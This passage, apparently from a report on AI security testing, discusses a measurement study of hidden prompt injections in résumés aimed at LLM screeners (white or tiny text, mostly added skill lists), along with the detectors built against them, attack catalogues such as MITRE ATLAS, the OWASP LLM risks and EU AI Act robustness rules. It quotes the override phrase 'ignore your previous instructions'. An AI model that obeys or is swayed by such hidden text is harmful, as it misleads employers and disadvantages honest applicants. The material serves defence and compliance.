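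The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the evidence: "We cannot prove it (yet)". An adversarial example doesn't show how it was made, and victims may never notice or report it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions, pointing out that attackers can't normally see such a detector's gradients or query it.

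Better evidence now exists for prompt injection in résumés. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the hiring company hireEZ for text that software can read but people can't see. One of their two detectors looks for signs such as tiny letters or text that nearly matches the background, then uses a language model to judge whether the text was hidden deliberately. The other compares an image of each page with the text that software extracts from it. hireEZ now uses both detectors in its products.

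About 1% of the résumés, or roughly 2,000, contained hidden injections. More than 90% of the injections gave the model no instructions and only added material such as lists of skills. A scanner that tests only for commands like "ignore your previous instructions" would miss most of them. Some applicants may not have been targeting language models, because hidden keywords also work on older software that counts matching words, and part of the data goes back six and a half years.

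These résumés support Apruzzese and colleagues' argument, since anyone with a word processor can turn text white. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 show that attackers will also do difficult work when the reward is large enough, but neither company described an attack that used gradients.

It makes sense for a company with limited time to test cheap attacks first, as the hidden-text check does. Other attacks can become cheap, though. The argument from 2023 depends on skilled labour being expensive, but AI agents can now do much of the work of designing a gradient attack.

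### Shared names for attacks

Two tools may report the same weakness under different names, which makes their results hard to combine. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, modelled on the one that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps for ordinary cyberattacks. MITRE now has such a catalogue, called ATLAS. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting access or stealing data, and includes case studies. Each technique has a code, so a scanner can attach the code for prompt injection to every such failure it finds.

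NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of the model's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. This helps testers describe exactly which attacker a result applies to.

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 OWASP list ranks prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more power to act than it needs. OWASP (2026) links each risk to entries in ATLAS and other catalogues, so a company can match entries across them.

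Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. The project's co-chair, Steve Wilson, told the security company ReversingLabs that for this edition it also collected records of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection kept first place even though relatively few of the records involve it. The records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. These sources are unlikely to include cases such as a job applicant hiding a list of skills in a résumé, so the low count may be a poor measure of how often injection happens.

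A team that uses a catalogue to decide what to test for also needs somewhere to run the tests. NIST offers Dioptra, a free platform on which a tester combines a model, a dataset, an attack and a defence. Dioptra runs the experiment and records the components and settings so that another team can repeat it. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend keeping similar records for any robustness test that a company uses as evidence, including the tool's exact version and whether anyone still maintains it.

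### What the law requires

NIST's taxonomy and Dioptra are voluntary, but Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" systems. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't specify a tool, a perturbation budget or an acceptable attack success rate.

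The article doesn't apply yet. High-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The new dates depend on the type of system:

| High-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems used for listed purposes, such as recruitment, education or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
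| Systems that are, or help keep safe, certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The applicant-scoring service falls in the first row. Its provider will assess its own compliance, because biometrics is currently the only listed purpose that can require an outside assessor. If the provider puts the service on the market before December 2027, the service is exempt until its design changes significantly. Replacing the language model might well count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether routine retraining would.

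Article 15 doesn't apply directly to road-sign classifiers in cars, because the EU regulates cars mainly through separate laws. The same is now true of machinery. For other regulated products, the European Commission can limit Article 15 where existing product law gives at least equal protection. It has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Such standards turn a general duty into requirements a company can check. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it meets the corresponding part of the law. The draft standard for cybersecurity, prEN 18282, covers the same attacks as Article 15. It also provides objective criteria for decisions about technical measures, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. The draft was open for public comment from 15 May to 14 July, according to CEN-CENELEC's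 *prEN 18282* (2026) page.

CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies that write these standards, have also shortened their procedure. Under a temporary measure described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a standard can skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well. They then defer comments from the enquiry to the next version. Companies get the standard sooner, but a weak test may be published even if an expert spots it during the enquiry.

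Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk", to test them against attacks, document the results and protect the models from theft. A company that builds an application on one of these models can't rely on those tests alone, because they don't cover the company's own instructions, documents or PDF reader.
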